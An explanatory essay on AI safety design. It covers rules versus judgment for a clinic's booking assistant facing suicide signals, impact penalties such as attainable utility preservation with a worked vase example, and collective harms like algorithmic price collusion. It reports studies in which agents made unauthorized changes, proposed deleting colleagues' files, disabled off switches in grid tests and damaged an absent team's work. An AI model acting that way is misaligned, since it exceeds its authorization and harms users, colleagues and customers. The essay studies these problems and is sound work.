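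OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version required models to obey developers' instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or a "safe completion". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions on things such as contributing to physical harm. A prohibition alone would not be enough for the patient, because the clinic's standard reply contains no harmful advice and she needs the assistant to do something.

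An emergency rule also works only if the model recognizes the emergency. Suppose the patient writes instead, "Please cancel everything. I won't be here after this week." She may be suicidal, or she may be moving to another city and making an ordinary request that the assistant is there to handle. If missing a suicidal patient is a thousand times as bad as giving a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it, then by the threshold formula for classifiers, the assistant should give the number whenever the chance that the patient is suicidal is above about 0.1%. It would then add the number to many ordinary cancellations. Most patients would lose only a few seconds, but some might find it upsetting. The clinic has to decide how much of this to accept.

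Developers have been working on this kind of recognition. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a change to the Model Spec that calls for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT. After the update, 65–80% fewer responses fell short of OpenAI's standard. That is a large improvement, but the percentage doesn't show how many poor responses remain.

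It also concerns ChatGPT itself, without a clinic's instruction to discuss only appointments. Outside researchers have also concentrated on general chatbots. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), people played fictional clients with different risk factors and annotated a chatbot's replies. A clinic can't assume that a model will respond just as well when it is instructed to turn away everything off topic. The clinic should run the same kind of test on its own assistant, with its instructions in place.

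### Rules or judgment for exceptions

No list of exceptions will be complete, so developers also have to decide what a model should do in cases its instructions don't cover. Anthropic mostly favors letting the model use its judgment. Its constitution for Claude says that rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It compares Claude to an experienced professional, whom an employer trusts to use judgment instead of a checklist.

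Their other main argument is that training a model on even a narrow behavior can change how it acts more widely, as happened when researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company replaced its earlier list of standalone principles because models need to understand the reasons for a rule to apply it well in new situations.

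Askell and Carlsmith concede that clear rules make a model more predictable, its violations easier to spot, and the model harder for users to talk into behaving badly. They think rules make most sense when errors would do severe harm or when a model's judgment may not be robust enough. This explains why the constitution can warn against always recommending professional help and still require a referral when a life is at risk. The referral rule covers far fewer conversations, and a mistake in one of them could be fatal.

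OpenAI defends a larger role for rules. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where everyone can agree on what counts as success, but argues that even a smarter model can't settle which trade-offs to make between values, so people still have to choose. A model also has little information beyond the current conversation. The booking assistant, for example, isn't told whether the patient lives alone or whether a nurse called her an hour ago.

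Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, adds the political argument that people can debate, adopt and record a rule that everyone can then follow, including those who disagreed with it. The essay compares models to human judges, who should use common sense in unforeseen cases to interpret the rules people have made, not to invent their own. Nossel, in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, similarly complains that Anthropic's document is "about vibes, not rights".

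The two companies' practices are closer than this dispute suggests. The essay's author questioned both ChatGPT and Claude and found their answers more similar than different. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the Model Spec around five values and called for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the Model Spec still consists of rules of action and that, if anything, the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has widened.

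The case for rules is stronger for a deliberately narrow system than for a general assistant, because whoever narrowed the task has already concluded that the system's judgment isn't reliable enough. Rules are also easier to enforce. After a patient is harmed, a clinic can check whether its assistant gave her an emergency number, but its staff might disagree about whether the assistant used good judgment.

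Still, a model can follow the referral rule and leave the patient no safer. She might reply that she has already called the helpline and won't do it again. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines replies at this point, including whether they ask about immediate danger and whether they still direct the user to another person or service. Its definition of a referral includes a passing reminder that a crisis line exists. An assistant could meet that definition by repeating the number, but a patient who has just refused to call probably needs a different answer. The clinic could write a second rule that alerts a nurse on duty, but if there is no nurse at that hour, the assistant has to choose what to say next.

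## Harm that a narrow task does outside its scope

A system can do exactly what its task requires and still cause harm through side effects, which are changes it makes to things its task did not concern. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the problem with an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user is in a wheelchair, and the user's mother is inside a burning building. The device can't understand speech, so the user sets it to favor outcomes in which the mother is farther from the building's center. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

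If the user adds a rule against explosions, the user's mother may instead leave the burning building by falling out of a window and breaking her neck. Another rule could protect her life, but the user also cares about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

A current language model would infer that the user wants her alive. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky says the essay is about how complex human values are, not about what an AI could understand. How far the example applies to a real system depends on how many plans the system can choose from. A stairlift with the goal "move this person downstairs" is fairly safe because it can do little else, but a system that searches millions of plans for the highest score may find one that its designer never thought to forbid.

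### Limits on goals and limits on effects

The user's request was already very narrow, since it concerned one person and one distance. It limited the device's goal but not what the device could change to reach it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call the missing limit the "do nothing else" part of a request.

Designers usually limit a system's side effects by listing what it may not touch, as with a geofence or an account that can't open medical records. This works if they can foresee what might go wrong, but often they can't. A list of lawful targets doesn't protect a family living next to one, and coding agents proposed deleting colleagues' files because nobody had told them not to. Limiting a system to advice doesn't solve the problem either, because people may carry out its plan without noticing the side effects. Some researchers have therefore looked for a general way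 to penalize a system for changing the world, which would protect a vase in the hallway even if nobody had thought to list it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give such an AI the goal of maximizing

**U = u − μR**

where u is its score on the task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. They measure impact by comparing the world in which the AI is on with the world in which nobody ever turned it on. One of their methods, "twenty billion questions", describes the world by a huge number of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is then the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. An AI that seized control of a country would disturb many of them, so the penalty could discourage this without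 anybody having written "don't seize control of a country".

Nobody could calculate R for the real world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a measure that a program can calculate in a small simulated one. It compares the states, or arrangements of the world, that the agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about from a baseline state, such as the one that would exist if it had done nothing. With c for the current state and b for the baseline,

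**penalty = the average, over all states x, of max(R(b, x) − R(c, x), 0)**

Here R(c, x) is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher the more easily the agent can reach x from c. Suppose a room contains two vases, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. There are four possible combinations of whole and broken vases. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

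Some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract the penalty from the task reward instead of forbidding such changes. The reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

### Attainable utility preservation

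Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking factory equipment, for example, interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, probably including the goal its designers should have specified. The method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the task reward with

**R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)**

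where

**PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|** and **SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

Both sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue.

- s is the current state, and a is the action the agent is considering.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Qᵢ(s, a) is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal.
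- λ sets how much the penalty counts.

SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units used to score the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and penalizing only losses would not discourage this.

For example, a robot has to cross a small room with a vase in the way.

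| Back left | Back middle | Back right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Vase | Destination |

A robot can reach its destination in two steps by going straight ahead and breaking a vase, or in four steps by going around it. It earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.1 for each step, so the direct route scores 0.8 and the detour 0.6. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot takes the direct route.

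The robot now has three auxiliary goals. Keeping the vase whole is worth 20 points. Standing in the back left square and standing on the destination are each worth 13 points, minus 2 for every square the robot still has to travel. The Q values for its first step are as follows.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step onto the vase | Step to the back row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase whole | 20 | 0 | 20 |
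| Stand in the back left square | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Stand on the destination | 9 | 11 | 7 |

SCALE is 20 + 11 + 9 = 40. Stepping onto the vase changes the three values by 20, 2 and 2, so PENALTY/SCALE is 24/40, or 0.6. Stepping to the back row changes them by 0, 2 and 2, which gives 4/40, or 0.1. Each later step of the detour also adds 0.1, bringing the detour's total to 0.4. Breaking the vase reduces SCALE to 20, so the second step of the direct route adds 0.2, bringing that route's total to 0.8.

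| Choice | Task reward | Penalty before λ | Total if λ = 0.25 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.6** | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Go around | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | **0.2** | −0.2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot breaks the vase if λ is below 0.5, goes around it if λ is between 0.5 and 1.5, and stays where it is if λ is higher.

### From grids to language-model agents

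Turner and colleagues' original experiments used five grids not much larger than this one. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that had the penalty and could predict the results of its actions passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent failed three. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues infer that actions that damage the ability to achieve one goal tend to damage the ability to achieve many others.

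In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program had derived from random exploration. On one task, the agent caused 61% fewer side effects than an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. Results on other tasks were weaker. On one, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and on another it removed 37% but also reduced the reward.

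Researchers now mostly study side effects in language-model agents by testing finished models or by adding programs that block risky actions, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent changed something without authorization in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket.

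Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice had sent two. On clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. Across all requests, the rate ranged from 5.5% to 25.9% depending on the model, although the models completed similar proportions of the tasks. Telling three of the models to confirm actions before taking them cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% but lowered their success rates by 13–17 percentage points. Newer models may do better.

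*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested something closer to the loss of options that the penalties measure. An agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change an event, but whatever it had read became permanent. In a quarter to three quarters of episodes, four of the five models read the record that locked the fact they needed to change. A one-sentence reminder in the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes for three of the four, and repeating it on every record removed most of them. These models could apparently work out which options they were about to lose, but often didn't do so without a reminder.

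*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with ratings from five separate small models, each of which rates every available action on one concern, such as harm, honesty or fairness. The penalty is the total difference between an action's ratings and those of a cautious baseline action. The program also raises λ after a violation and lowers it otherwise, to keep violations near a chosen rate.

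Overman and Bayati tried this on a text adventure game whose choices have ethical labels, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting. Without the penalty, the agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and its average reward was 54. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward dropped by about a quarter, to 39.5. They caution that controlling an average rate is less suitable for preventing very rare catastrophes.

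### Where values enter the penalty

Designers who use these penalties still have to choose a baseline, decide what to measure and set the size of the penalty. Each choice affects which changes the agent avoids, even though the penalties are appealing because they seem not to require a theory of what matters.

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt because nobody can restore the sushi once the customer eats it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem but creates another. An agent that is rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

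Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment prevented both behaviors, but doing nothing isn't always acceptable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent stopped steering, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that such tasks need a baseline policy known to be safe, which is hard to design. Overman and Bayati's baseline in the adventure game is the action with the fewest ethical violations, so it openly depends on someone's view of ethics.

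The choice of what to measure matters just as much. If the robot's designer drops "keep the vase whole" from the auxiliary goals, every step has a penalty of 4/20, or 0.2. The direct route then has a total penalty of 0.4 and the detour 0.8, which gives the robot an extra reason to break the vase. Random goals make such an omission less likely, but they can depend only on differences that the system represents. If a cleaning robot classifies both a child's drawing and a receipt simply as paper, no set of random goals will make it treat them differently.

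Newer methods require similar choices. *POLAR* (2026) describes a program that scores an agent's actions by how far they can be reversed. If a later action can only partly make up for the first, the score is

**w × (1 − loss)**

where people set both w and the loss in advance. With w at 1 and the loss from canceling and rebooking a flight at 0.2, the score would be 0.8. Someone flying to a funeral might put the loss much higher. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the rate of unauthorized changes halves, from 15.2% to 7.6%, if only changes visible outside the organization count.

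The size of the penalty expresses how much the task is worth compared with everything else. In the grid, λ = 1 protects the vase and λ = 2 stops the delivery. Stopping the delivery might be fine for a parcel of socks but not for insulin. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest starting with a very large penalty and reducing it until the AI does something useful, but warn that one small reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

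A penalty on impact can also discourage an agent from preventing harm. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine asking a low-impact AI to aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. It would not do it, because saving the planet is an enormous change. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate on the assumption that the other is off. Each then predicts that the laser will miss, so its own answer will have little effect. This approach requires people to recognize the emergency and set up the exception, and it fails if either AI can detect that the other is on.

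The pallet in Turner and colleagues' grid shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The agent passes the test by letting the pallet reach the person, presumably a worker who is waiting for it. If the pallet were a runaway cart, the agent should stop it, but the grid and the penalty would be the same. Lindner and colleagues argue that the measures still need a notion of value because an agent's effects can be good, bad or neutral. The penalties save designers from having to foresee every object an agent might break, but somebody still has to decide which changes are worth preventing.

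### Harm by accumulation

Even a well-chosen penalty on a single system can miss harm that many small decisions cause together. Suppose a navigation app sends drivers past a school because this saves each of them two minutes, and each extra car has a one in ten million chance of hitting a child. Any one recommendation has almost no impact compared with doing nothing. But if 3,000 drivers a day follow the advice, the chance that one of them hits a child within a year is about 10%. Someone should weigh that risk against the 36,500 hours that drivers save, but the app doesn't make this comparison when it answers a single request.

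Automated pricing is a well-studied case. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two programs set prices for competing sellers. Each program had the narrow task of learning, by trial and error, which prices earned its seller the most. It could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous round. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

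In the main version, each product cost 1 to supply. Sellers who competed normally would have charged about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would have charged about 1.92. Over 1,000 simulated markets, the programs' profits ended up on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices, so undercutting was unprofitable. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

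These markets were much simpler than real ones, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A company could do much of that learning in simulation before using a program to set real prices, but the program would still have to adapt to rivals it had not trained with. Even so, the experiment shows that high prices can result when every program does only its assigned task. When both sellers charge 1.80, customers can't switch to one charging 1.47, and neither program's task includes judging whether that is fair to them.

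Language-model agents can also cause harm together through actions that each has permission to take. In tests from *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), agents with separate tasks did each other favors when a reviewer was unavailable, and some of these favors damaged the work of an absent team.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch rather than a general solution. It might stop AIs from deliberately working together, but it wouldn't keep cars away from the school, because that harm doesn't depend on AIs working together. To prevent it, someone has to count all the cars on the street and have the authority to limit them. A city could close the street to through traffic at certain hours, after deciding how much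 to delay drivers to make the children safer.
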